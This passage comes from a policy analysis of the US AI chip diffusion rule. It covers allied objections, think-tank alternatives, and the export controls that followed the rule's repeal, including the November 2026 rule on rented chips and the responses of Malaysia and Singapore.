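Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in tier 1 and the other 17 were in tier 2. On the day of the announcement, two members of the European Commission, the EU's executive, objected in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. They said the EU should be able to buy American chips "without limitations" because it was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of artificial divisions in the single market, where goods and services are supposed to move freely. A French cloud company, for instance, could have expanded without limit in Germany but kept no more than 7% of its computing power in Poland.

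Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, said that leaving Poland out of tier 1 showed Washington "does not understand that it has a loyal ally", according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). His ministry said nobody had consulted it. Poland was one of 19 NATO members, out of 32, outside tier 1. (The Wilson Center's figure of 22 is too high.) An Israeli embassy official similarly complained that leaving Israel out misrepresented its relationship with the United States.

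BIS made matters worse in how it drew up the list. The draft that Glueck described in December had 20 trusted partners, including Poland and Switzerland, but the final list had 18 and left both out. In a Reuters story carried in GrayCyan's *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions*, Standerski said that the Biden administration could not give Poland a specific reason for putting it in tier 2. He thought Poland had a good chance of moving up. Swissinfo reported that the Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, also tried to get his country's placement overturned.

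These governments wanted a better rank, or in the Commission's case one rank for the whole EU. None asked Washington to stop ranking countries. The essay in The Diplomat, by contrast, objected to keeping nearly the whole world a generation behind. Its objection was about fairness between states, so moving Poland to a higher tier wouldn't have answered it.

### What would have satisfied each critic

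The differences are easier to see in what each critic wanted changed.

| Critic | Wanted removed | Accepted or wanted kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | The whole rule | No part of it |
| Oracle | The whole rule, until BIS had consulted industry | Controls on China and on very large clusters |
| Microsoft | Caps, and tier 2 status for friendly countries | Security standards and limits on use |
| Wilson Center | Caps and limits on location | Licensing, approved operators, controls on model weights |
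| European Commission | Limits on EU members | Cooperation with Washington on security |
| Poland | Its place in tier 2 | Tier 1, which it hoped to join |

Nvidia said the rule did nothing for security. Microsoft said the rule's data centre standards would help keep chips from reaching China, and asked for more money for the Commerce Department to enforce them. The Wilson Center likewise called the licensing requirement and the controls on model weights sound. Washington could have satisfied both Microsoft and the Wilson Center by removing the numerical caps and keeping much of the rest of the rule, though Nvidia would still have opposed what remained.

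Europe's later conduct suggests that it minded the limits more than the conditions. In an August 2025 trade agreement, the EU said it planned to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt technology security requirements in line with those of the United States. Washington would then try to make the exports easier, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). That exchange closely resembles the government-to-government assurances in the diffusion rule. EU members had resented such terms when Washington imposed them on some members, but the EU accepted them when it negotiated as a bloc.

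Companies and governments also disagreed about the purpose of selling more chips. Oracle wanted American firms to supply enough of the world to squeeze out Chinese competitors, while the Baltic ministers wanted chips to develop their own AI industries. In June 2026, after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, Henna Virkkunen said the dispute showed Europe's need for "technological sovereignty". The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026) reported that she urged governments to adopt measures reducing dependence on American and Asian technology. Her reaction supports the critics' claim that American restrictions make allies hedge. It also suggests that some allies would hedge against an American supplier that flooded their market.

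The critics disagreed about whether 50,000 chips was a small number. Glueck thought the permitted quantities were too low even for ordinary cloud work. The Diplomat's essayist thought the cap might not stop anyone from building a leading model, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained one on little more than 2,000 weaker chips. Both can be right, since serving millions of users takes many more chips than one efficient training run. But if the essayist was right, the caps would have obstructed commercial cloud services without protecting the American lead in models.

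### Did the rule favour the largest American cloud companies?

Patel and colleagues wrote that BIS had designed the rule to give Microsoft, Amazon and Google a significant advantage over foreign cloud companies. They called the result "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator ends up serving the firms it regulates. Writing for Brookings, Villasenor warned that a "cartel of privileged companies" would grow close to its overseers, keep newcomers out and benefit as scarcity raised prices. Rhodium Group thought other countries might bring competition cases if they saw the approval system as protecting American incumbents.

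Part of the advantage came from the single approval that only tier 1 companies could get. The costs of security audits and reporting are less of a burden for a company with hundreds of sites than for one with three. The ratios also allowed larger companies to put more chips in a given country. Under the same 7% limit, a company with two million H100 equivalents could have put 140,000 of them in Malaysia, while a company with 60,000 could have put 4,200 there.

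According to Rhodium Group, supporters of the rule replied that the ratios only reflected where computing power already was, with well over half of it in the United States, and would have little immediate effect. BIS presented approved status as a way to "facilitate" exports. Smaller companies could also apply for national status, buy under the country cap or use the small-order exemption. Patel and colleagues themselves expected CoreWeave, the Emirati company G42 and most of the other large specialist AI cloud firms to be unaffected.

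The companies expected to benefit from the rule also opposed it. Microsoft campaigned against the caps, and the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, opposed the regulation, eWeek reported. Oracle's Glueck said officials had told the industry they were protecting large American cloud companies from foreign competition, and he answered, "we don't need a ride". Oracle may have had a particular reason to reject this protection, since Patel and colleagues found it far over the limits and expected it to lose more than any other large American cloud company.

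This opposition shows that the big companies expected to lose something, but the rule could still have favoured them, because a company can lose sales and still gain on its smaller rivals. SemiAnalysis found Microsoft close to its limit in Malaysia, which would explain why Microsoft wanted the numbers removed. It wanted to keep the strict standards, which a company of its size can afford to meet. The evidence supports the claim that the rule favoured large firms from tier 1, the largest of which were American. It doesn't establish that those firms wrote the rule or that BIS had their profits in mind. BIS had a security reason to prefer a few big operators within reach of American law, which would have produced the same pattern.

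The preference for American companies continued after the rule's repeal. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS began requiring licences in November 2026 for advanced chips going to Brazil, Malaysia and three other countries, but excluded sales to qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parent companies. In the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) called this a carve-out for the big American cloud companies. The exclusion is in one respect narrower than the old arrangement, because a French or Japanese company could have applied for universal status but does not qualify for the exclusion.

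### The Trump administration's reasons

When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, it gave reasons that the rule's critics had been repeating since January. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, the department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, as companies had complained, and undermined diplomatic relations, as allies had.

The department did not adopt Nvidia's view that controls outside China were pointless. BIS announced further steps to strengthen chip controls worldwide on the same day. In November 2026, BIS (2026) described American policy as promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes while keeping sensitive technology from those who would use it against the United States. Most of the rule's critics and most of the officials who wrote it could have agreed with that description.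 The administration itself objected to the quotas and the public ranking of friendly countries, and it gave diversion as its reason for the new licence requirements in the five countries it named.

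## Positions between the two

Several American think tanks accepted the rule's aims but wanted a different design. They mostly agreed with BIS that the largest clusters should stay with the United States and its close partners, and that big foreign buyers should meet security conditions. They disagreed about who should face a limit and how much the US government should help everyone else buy American technology.

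### Capping only the countries that could overtake

CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), a comment the think tank sent to BIS in April, was the most favorable of these proposals to the existing rule. CNAS thought that the rule had risks but could help preserve the American lead, and warned that even a short pause would let buyers stockpile and smuggle chips. But it recommended "cap-like restrictions" for countries able to leapfrog the United States, and named only the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Both have the money and energy for very large clusters, and rulers who can override local objections. CNAS wanted small quantities of chips to keep moving easily to other countries.

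A cap on two Gulf states serves a different purpose from the BIS caps, which were meant partly to limit how many chips could leak from any one country. It would do nothing about leaks from Malaysia, for example. The CNAS proposal therefore relied more on enforcement, and CNAS urged officials to write only rules they had the capacity to enforce. But the proposal would have offended far fewer governments, because it would not have capped countries like Poland and Switzerland, which nobody expected to overtake the United States.

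CNAS also wanted to keep the controls on model weights, because a Chinese customer can train a model on rented chips in an allied country. Under the rule, that customer would have needed a licence to send a frontier model's weights to China. If the administration dropped this control, CNAS wanted chip licences to require cloud companies to check the identity of anyone renting a frontier-scale amount of computing power.

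### A simpler set of tiers

Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) appeared a week before exporters had to comply. Its authors wanted to keep three groups of countries, with these changes:

- put the whole EU, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland in the top group;
- tell governments in the middle group that they could move up;
- give India a higher cap, because it would soon reach 50,000 H100 equivalents;
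- cut the licence-free allowance from 1,700 H100 equivalents per company a year to about 300;
- drop the 7% limit on any one country, but still make the big American cloud companies build most of their AI computing power at home.

The smaller allowance was meant to make smuggling through front companies harder. To collect 6,000 H100s in a year without a licence, a smuggler would have needed four front companies under the old allowance and twenty under the new one. But Carnegie also proposed doubling the allowance every year for three years to keep up with better chips. That would have raised it to 2,400, which is above the original figure, and the smuggler would then have needed only three front companies. Chip performance has been doubling about every 1.9 years, according to an estimate that CSIS cites. At that rate, performance would roughly triple over the three years, while the allowance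 would grow eightfold.

Dropping the 7% limit is hard to reconcile with what CNAS wanted. Without it, a company with a million H100 equivalents could have put 250,000 in the UAE instead of 70,000. Carnegie argued that the limit added little security, since approved operators had to meet the same standards everywhere. That is a fair answer to worries about theft and smuggling, but not to the worry that one Gulf state might accumulate a leading share of the world's computing power.

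Carnegie considered three alternatives to tiers and rejected them all. The first was to restrict close allies too, but American companies would then lose access to sites with plentiful power in Australia, Canada and Norway. Japan and the Netherlands might also stop cooperating on controls over chipmaking equipment. The second was repeal without a replacement, which would give away Washington's leverage, and Carnegie expected smugglers to switch to another route whenever officials closed one. The third was to bargain with every country separately. Four departments can object to a licence application or add conditions to it, and Carnegie thought putting thousands of applications through this process without an overall policy was "a recipe for exporting nothing at all".

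Carnegie advised Washington not to specify what a country must do to reach the top group, so that officials could keep their bargaining power. But in May 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, advised the Bureau of Industry and Security to publish criteria, such as how well a country screens foreign investment, whether its export controls match American ones, and how it protects university research. Poland had complained that nobody could tell it why it was in tier 2, and with published criteria it would at least have learned what it lacked. But some of the foundation's other criteria, such as alignment with American foreign policy, would have left officials nearly as much discretion as before.

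IAPS would have required every importing country, including allies, to uphold American export controls or face strict import limits. A government's place in the top group would then depend on its conduct, and it could lose that place.

### How long a hierarchy can last

Harithas (2025), who wrote the CSIS paper on the rule, was less interested in where BIS had drawn the lines than in how long other countries would put up with them. He thought the arrangement would hold only while three things remained true:

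- complying cost a country less than switching to another supplier;
- alternative chips and software were too inefficient to serve even as a mid-range substitute;
- China's AI industry developed more slowly than Washington expected.

Harithas thought tier 2 countries might form a bloc of their own, which he called a "Third Way", rather than turn to China as other critics warned. He expected governments to begin by steering their capped supply of chips towards national projects, and perhaps to pool it with their neighbours. Richer countries would then invest in simpler chips for particular industrial tasks, possibly using RISC-V, a chip architecture that anyone may build on. These chips would not have to match Nvidia's, as long as they were good enough and Washington could not take them away.

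The rule might also have pushed these countries towards open models, because BIS did not control weights that a developer had published. But Harithas argued that a tier 2 developer would probably have to rent the computing power for a frontier model, and that a cautious cloud company might refuse because the developer could not prove before training that it would publish the weights.

Harithas conceded that most work on RISC-V chips for AI was at an early stage. Malaysia, Indonesia and India, all likely members of a bloc, were also competing to attract data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes a joint venture between France and the UAE worth more than $30 billion, which shows that middle powers will work together. But the two countries were in different tiers under the old system, and the venture is meant to build data centres rather than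 an independent chip industry.

To prevent a bloc from forming, Harithas proposed a "Tier 2A" for countries that had invested heavily in data centres and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. These countries would get larger caps and faster approval for their companies. He also suggested revising the caps every year, because he estimated that the basic allowance of 50,000 H100s would be equivalent to only about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027.

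Malaysia shows why tier 2A would have needed a condition about customers as well as re-exports. Its data centre capacity was expected to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, so it had more to lose than any other tier 2 country. But ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts of that capacity. A Malaysian promise to stop illegal re-exports would not have affected those leases, because the chips would have stayed in the country.

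Harithas thought it more likely than not that the Trump administration would keep and expand the rule. Three months later, the administration announced that it would drop the rule.

### Selling more, on security terms

After the caps ended, the debate turned to what Washington should offer. The research organisation GovAI had already called for "strategic promotion" alongside controls in *Export Controls and Export Promotion*. Egan (2025) developed a version of this in *Global Compute and National Security*, a July report for CNAS. Under that plan, the United States and its closest allies would keep the largest clusters, and American companies, with government help, would supply smaller amounts of computing power to the rest of the world.

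Egan proposed separate agreements with six countries. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could become competitors, so they would get chips with safeguards to stop them overtaking the United States. She suggested the abandoned rule's security requirements as a starting point for these two agreements. Without agreements, India and Brazil might move closer to China. If American companies ran short of power at home, Australia could provide land and energy for frontier clusters, and the United Kingdom could contribute research talent and expertise. Egan thought Washington should rely only on Australia and the United Kingdom for frontier projects abroad, which made her inner circle much smaller than BIS's. Carnegie had wanted a larger one.

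Lu and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Other AI Race*, were more concerned with countries that could not afford large clusters. They wanted the government to concentrate on a few big markets, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, and to offer cheap loans and help with public services as well as data centres. One reason was that Chinese cloud companies typically charged 20% to 40% less than American ones in Southeast Asia.

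In return, Washington would ask only for commitments about technology. Governments would cooperate on export controls and data centre security, and local companies that received many chips would remove Chinese networking equipment and cut financial ties with American adversaries. Lu and Winter-Levy warned against demanding a complete break with China or sweeping trade concessions. If Washington refused to accept any Chinese technology in a partner country, they wrote, it might be limited to partners like Costa Rica and Uruguay.

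These commitments are narrow compared with a full trade negotiation, but much the same as those the diffusion rule required of approved operators. The main difference is that BIS relied on scarcity to make companies accept its terms, while Lu and Winter-Levy relied on money and practical help.

*An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), proposes a similar plan for treaty allies and for "swing states", the countries that both Washington and Beijing are courting. FAI doubts that companies would serve these markets well on their own, because they might chase the most lucrative customers or sell chips to prestige projects that are likely to fail. It wants officials to organise exporters into groups, negotiate with host governments and share the financial risk.

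The government probably does not have enough money for this. The Institute for Progress (IFP) counted about $305 billion of lending authority at the two main agencies over six years, or roughly $51 billion a year. That also had to cover energy, transport and other projects. IFP expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Public loans could matter in a country those companies have neglected, such as Nigeria, but would hardly change their plans elsewhere.

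Phillips-Robins and colleagues also found that money was not the main obstacle. In their financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, while doubling electricity prices costs it $441 million. They concluded that governments should speed up permits and grid connections instead of paying subsidies. But of the ten countries their model covers, India is the only one that Lu and Winter-Levy also had in mind.

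Demand may also be too low. Egan called a data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya "a successful template". The project had reportedly stalled by the time IFP published its advice, and IFP used it as a warning against building more than customers want.

IFP preferred that American companies run data centres abroad and rent out the computing power, at least in countries that were not close allies. The operator could then check its customers and cut off any who broke the rules. IFP also wanted baseline security measures wherever foreigners would get direct access to large numbers of chips. In December, CNAS (2025) similarly suggested that an exporter's obligations should depend on which part of an AI system it supplied.

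Many governments fear the operator's power to cut off a customer. According to Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), partners decide how their AI systems are set up, but the chips, models and cloud services underneath remain American or under American control. IFP suggested local data centres and confidential computing, which protects a customer's data while a chip is processing it. Neither would stop an American company or the US government from ending the service. The Commerce Department faces the same problem in its export programme, which opened for applications in April 2026. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) suggested that the programme's success might depend on solving it.

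### What triggers a limit

| Proposal | Main trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, April 2025 | Country | Caps for the UAE and Saudi Arabia |
| Carnegie Endowment, May 2025 | Country, then size of order | Licences above about 300 H100s in the middle group, and country caps |
| CSIS | Country, adjusted for enforcement | Larger caps for Tier 2A |
| Egan | Cluster size, then country | Largest clusters only in the US and its closest allies |
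| Lu and Winter-Levy | Operator | Security terms for companies receiving many chips |
| IFP | Operator and quantity | Safeguards where foreigners control many chips directly |
| FAI | Country, for support more than limits | Help for allies and swing states |

None of these proposals relied mainly on end use, although that is what everyone ultimately cares about. Officials can count chips and look up a buyer's owners before a shipment leaves, but they learn what the buyer does with the chips only later, if at all. CNAS's identity checks for large cloud customers come closest to relying on end use.

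Suppose a Brazilian company wants to buy 20,000 H100s for a data centre in São Paulo. CNAS's caps would not affect it. Carnegie's plan would require a licence, and the purchase would use 40% of Brazil's allowance. Harithas might have given Brazil a larger allowance. Lu and Winter-Levy would help to finance the project if the company removed its Chinese networking equipment, and IFP would prefer that an American company ran the site. If the buyer turned out to be a front for a Chinese laboratory, only the Carnegie and CSIS plans would limit how many chips Brazil could lose this way, while the others would depend on somebody noticing the deception.

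## What Washington did after dropping the tiers

The Trump administration had no replacement ready when it abandoned the AI diffusion rule in May 2025. Over the next 18 months it tried most of the triggers the think tanks had proposed. It bargained with individual buyers, set a ratio for one class of chip, drafted a rule based on the size of orders, and finally named countries again.

### Deals with the Gulf states

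Two days after the Commerce Department said it would drop the rule, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi to announce a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres. By comparison, Malaysia expected to have about 3.5 gigawatts nationwide in 2027. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

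The White House said the UAE had made two main commitments in return. It would bring its security regulations closer to American ones, including protections against diversion, and it would pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. The first commitment is similar to the government-to-government assurances in the diffusion rule. The second resembles the requirement that American cloud companies keep half their computing power on US soil, except that a foreign government would pay for the data centres.

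In November 2025, six months after the announcements, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. SemiAnalysis had calculated a country's basic cap at 13,166 GB300s over three years, so each company could buy more than two and a half times what its whole country could have imported under the cap. But G42 could also have applied to become an approved national operator, which would have allowed it about 320,000 H100 equivalents by 2027, compared with the roughly 133,000 it was authorised to buy.

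The buyers, G42 and Humain, had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department called rigorous but did not set out in its announcement. Under the diffusion rule, any operator could read BIS's conditions for approval and work out what it would have to change, whereas these terms were between Washington and the two companies.

CNAS had wanted to cap two countries, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The administration instead made them its first big customers. It limited each company's purchase, but officials could raise the limit at the next negotiation without changing any regulation.

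The Gulf deals led to some exports, despite Carnegie's warning that bargaining with every country separately would end in "exporting nothing at all". But those exports went to two rich governments that could offer large investments and had the president's attention. A country like Kenya has much less to offer, and six months is a long time for a company to wait for chips that improve every year.

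### Help for exporters

The administration had another policy for countries that Trump was not going to visit. In July 2025 he signed an executive order creating a programme to promote American AI exports. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, models, applications and security measures, and the government supports the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The Commerce Department opened the programme for applications in April 2026. It is close to what the Foundation for American Innovation and Lu and Winter-Levy wanted.

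The programme sets no limits of its own, and the companies must still obey export controls. But it let Washington offer foreign buyers cheaper finance as well as permission, and a buyer might accept American security terms to get that finance. Whether the offer is enough to persuade buyers depends on the money available, which looked small beside the cloud companies' own spending.

### A ratio for China

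Meanwhile, Washington relaxed its policy towards China, the target of every version of the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule issued in January, moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covered chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which was by then behind the newest models.

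Under the conditions BIS published in the Federal Register, a seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States for use there. The exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for American users. The Chinese buyer must also check its own customers to keep forbidden parties from using the chips remotely.

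The 50% limit is a loose cap. If Nvidia sold 200,000 H200s in the United States, it could apply to sell 100,000 in China, twice what BIS would have let Poland import over three years under its basic cap. The number allowed also rises with American demand, the feature that Oracle's Ken Glueck had objected to in the diffusion rule's 7% limit. The January limit protects American buyers' priority but does much less to restrict how many chips China can buy, although BIS can still refuse individual licences.

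### The leaked draft of early 2026

The administration came closest to a new worldwide system in a draft that leaked to the press early in 2026 and that Karen Freifeld reported on for Reuters. Nobody outside the government had to comply with it, and its details might have changed before publication. As reported, it would have required a licence for exports to every destination, with terms that depended on the size of the order:

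- fewer than 1,000 GB300s, with the lightest review;
- larger orders, up to 100,000;
- 200,000 or more, for which Washington would want assurances from the buyer's government or investment in the United States.

These sizes are far larger than those in the diffusion rule. A thousand GB300s do about as much computing as 3,800 H100s, more than double the old yearly exemption for small buyers. An order for 100,000 GB300s would have been more than seven times the basic country cap. The top category was for projects on the scale of the Abu Dhabi campus, and its terms look like an attempt to turn the UAE's deal into standard terms for such projects.

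A system based on order size would have answered some of the complaints about tiers. Poland and Germany would have faced the same requirements, so the European Commission could no longer have objected that the rules divided the single market. But the rules would have become equal by ending German companies' freedom to buy without a licence.

The draft would also have made the way officials counted orders more important. A buyer who wanted 5,000 GB300s could have split the purchase into six orders of about 830 each, unless BIS added them up. The diffusion rule had guarded against this with yearly totals per parent company and the country caps, but the draft as reported had no fixed total for any country.

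The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026 and had nothing to put in its place.

### Which rules still applied to Chinese-owned buyers?

The diffusion rule caused legal confusion because it was unenforced but not yet repealed. Since 2023 exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The diffusion rule moved that requirement to a different section of the regulations. When BIS then announced that it would not enforce the rule, exporters reasonably asked whether it had suspended the older requirement too, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains.

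BIS answered no in guidance in May 2026, a year after the question arose, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). The requirement predated the diffusion rule and had never stopped applying. BIS's promise not to enforce covered only licence requirements based on a shipment's destination, and only where no such company was involved.

The licence requirement depends on ownership at the time of sale, and the guidance did little about chips already in use. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026), BIS said that, until further notice, the guidance did not require genuine data centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations to stop using or servicing their chips.

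The guidance also did not affect renting, so a Chinese company could lease thousands of H100s from a Malaysian operator. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export. The House of Representatives tried to close the gap on 12 January 2026 by passing the Remote Access Security Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled goods over the internet.

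### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS closed much of the gap with a rule of 19 November 2026 (91 FR 74970). The rule controls the chips used to provide rented computing power, rather than the renting itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or Country Group D:5. "Knowledge" in American export law includes being aware that something is very probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects sellers and operators to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

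A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts the total at one data centre or across several networked to work as a unit. A Chinese company might therefore still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run many smaller jobs.

The threshold is low if the aim is to stop frontier training. The diffusion rule would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster of 760 H100s, running at 40% of its maximum speed on 16-bit numbers, would need over ten years to reach that total. BIS has in effect replaced a control on what a Chinese customer could take away from a rented cluster with a limit on the cluster's size, and the new limit applies at a much smaller amount of computing power.

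Several features make the rule hard to avoid:

- It applies to data centres everywhere, including Norway and Japan, which were in tier 1.
- If an operator starts serving Chinese companies after its chips arrive, the change can itself require a licence.
- Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
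- Exporters cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts.

BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese companies from renting. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products to show a user. ByteDance could presumably use its leased capacity in Malaysia to choose videos for TikTok, but the operator would need a licence to let ByteDance train a large language model on the same chips. Here BIS relies on end use, which none of the think tanks had made their main trigger, and leaves the operator to find out what its customers are doing.

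BIS issued the rule while members of Congress and others in Washington were scrutinising Megaspeed, a Chinese company that had reportedly arranged $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS normally writes export controls, but it announced that this one was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule took effect without prior public comment, and comments are open until 19 January 2027.

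### Five named countries

In the same rule, BIS required licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries. It said these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also restored the licence requirements that older country groups, which include Saudi Arabia and the UAE, had faced before the diffusion rule.

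Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt in the five countries, as long as the exporter files reports. The exemption pushes those countries towards the American-run data centres that the Institute for Progress preferred. It fits less well with the plan of Lu and Winter-Levy, who had named Brazil and Indonesia among the big markets that Washington should court, because a Brazilian cloud company now has more paperwork than its American competitor in São Paulo.

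Small local buyers may be worse off than they would have been in tier 2. The diffusion rule created three licence exceptions, including the one for small orders. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS repealed "a number of" exceptions and kept one for chip manufacturing. If the small-order exception was among those repealed, as this suggests, a university in Bangkok that wants 50 H100s will need a licence it would not have needed in tier 2.

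The rule also makes it harder for companies in these countries to design their own chips. Foundries such as TSMC must presume that an advanced chip is meant for a data centre, and therefore controlled, unless they can show otherwise. BIS has removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in countries that need licences for AI chips. Harithas had thought that tier 2 countries might respond to caps by developing simpler chips of their own. A Malaysian firm that tried this would probably need a foreign foundry to make any advanced design, and BIS now has more say over whether it can use one.

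Along with the tiers, BIS dropped most of the diffusion rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. That rule lets BIS control chips made abroad with American technology, so the agency can still regulate a sale between two foreign companies.

### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

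Singapore's government first defended the country's reputation, saying on 16 November that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with it to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The next day, two ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and American officials, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Singapore did not challenge Washington's right to impose the licences in either statement.

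Malaysia had more to lose because it had attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, still said on 18 November that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government also asked Washington to clarify the rule and began looking into alleged re-exports. It planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once it had the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

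Two weeks later Johari told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the rule because they had no proper records of who was buying the chips. He asked Washington for the importers' names, as CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported. Washington wants host governments to stop evasion, but exporters report to Washington, so the American government may know more than the Malaysian one about the chips in Malaysia.

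On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia would accept conditions on American companies but not on Chinese or other foreign ones, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports. Under the condition he described, chips that American companies make in Malaysia could be exported only to the United States. The November rule has no such condition in its main provisions. It concerns advanced chips going into Malaysia, and it exempts American companies there. Anwar may have been talking about a wider trade negotiation. He insisted that Chinese companies must be free to invest and make chips for their own markets, which leaves open what Malaysia would do about Chinese companies that rent American chips in Johor.

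Malaysia has reason to cooperate anyway. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and listed import restrictions and a downgrade in their export control status among the possible consequences.

### Tiers under another name?

| Step | What triggers a control | Limit on quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf approvals, November 2025 | Individual buyer | 35,000 GB300s per company |
| China rule, January 2026 | Type of chip, for China and Macau | 50% of US sales of the same product |
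| Leaked draft, withdrawn March 2026 | Size of order | No fixed total reported |
| Guidance, May 2026 | Buyer's headquarters or parent | None |
| November 2026 rule, data centres | Customer's headquarters or parent | Licence above 12 million TPP |
| November 2026 rule, five countries | Country, unless the buyer is American | No country cap |

The November rule still sorts countries. Shipping to Poland or Germany does not in itself require a licence, shipping to Malaysia or the UAE does, and China faces the strictest treatment. A country can move down, which BIS called "downgrading". People who objected to the tiers because they thought Washington should not grade other countries can make much the same objection to this rule.

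For most of the countries that complained in 2025, however, the change is large. The middle group used to include nearly every country outside the 18 partners. Now it consists of the older groups and five countries that BIS says pose a particular risk. Poland, Switzerland and India are no longer in it. Washington now names the countries it distrusts rather than exempting the few it trusts. This offends fewer governments but is harsher on the countries it names, because tier 2 at least put Singapore in the same group as Switzerland.

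Removing the country caps changes the system more than the new list does. Suppose a Malaysian company applies to buy 60,000 H100s. Under the diffusion rule, BIS would have had to refuse an unapproved buyer once Malaysia reached its cap, unless the government had negotiated a larger one. Now BIS can grant the whole order. It can also hold up an order for 600, and the company has no published running total from which to guess its chances. Local buyers no longer compete for a shared allowance, but they also can't count on BIS to presume approval up to a known number.

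Without the caps, officials in Washington can be generous to a trustworthy buyer and need not defend an arbitrary figure of 50,000. But if they license front companies by mistake, no cap limits the damage. The case for dropping the caps therefore depends heavily on how well BIS can tell honest buyers from dishonest ones, and on how much smuggling passes through countries that are not on its list.

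## Does stopping diversion need controls on every country?

Supporters of the AI diffusion rule and most of its critics wanted fewer chips to reach China illegally. Supporters thought this required licences and caps across the whole middle tier, because smugglers could use any country in it. Critics wanted to let most countries buy freely and have investigators focus on the few places and companies where chips go missing.

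Much of this disagreement is about how many chips smugglers move, whether they rely on a few huge purchases or many small ones, and how easily they can switch countries. There is some evidence on each point, but none of it is very good.

### How many chips reach China?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips directly. CNAS (2023) guessed that China would get hundreds of controlled AI chips that year, or possibly the low thousands. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number for 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

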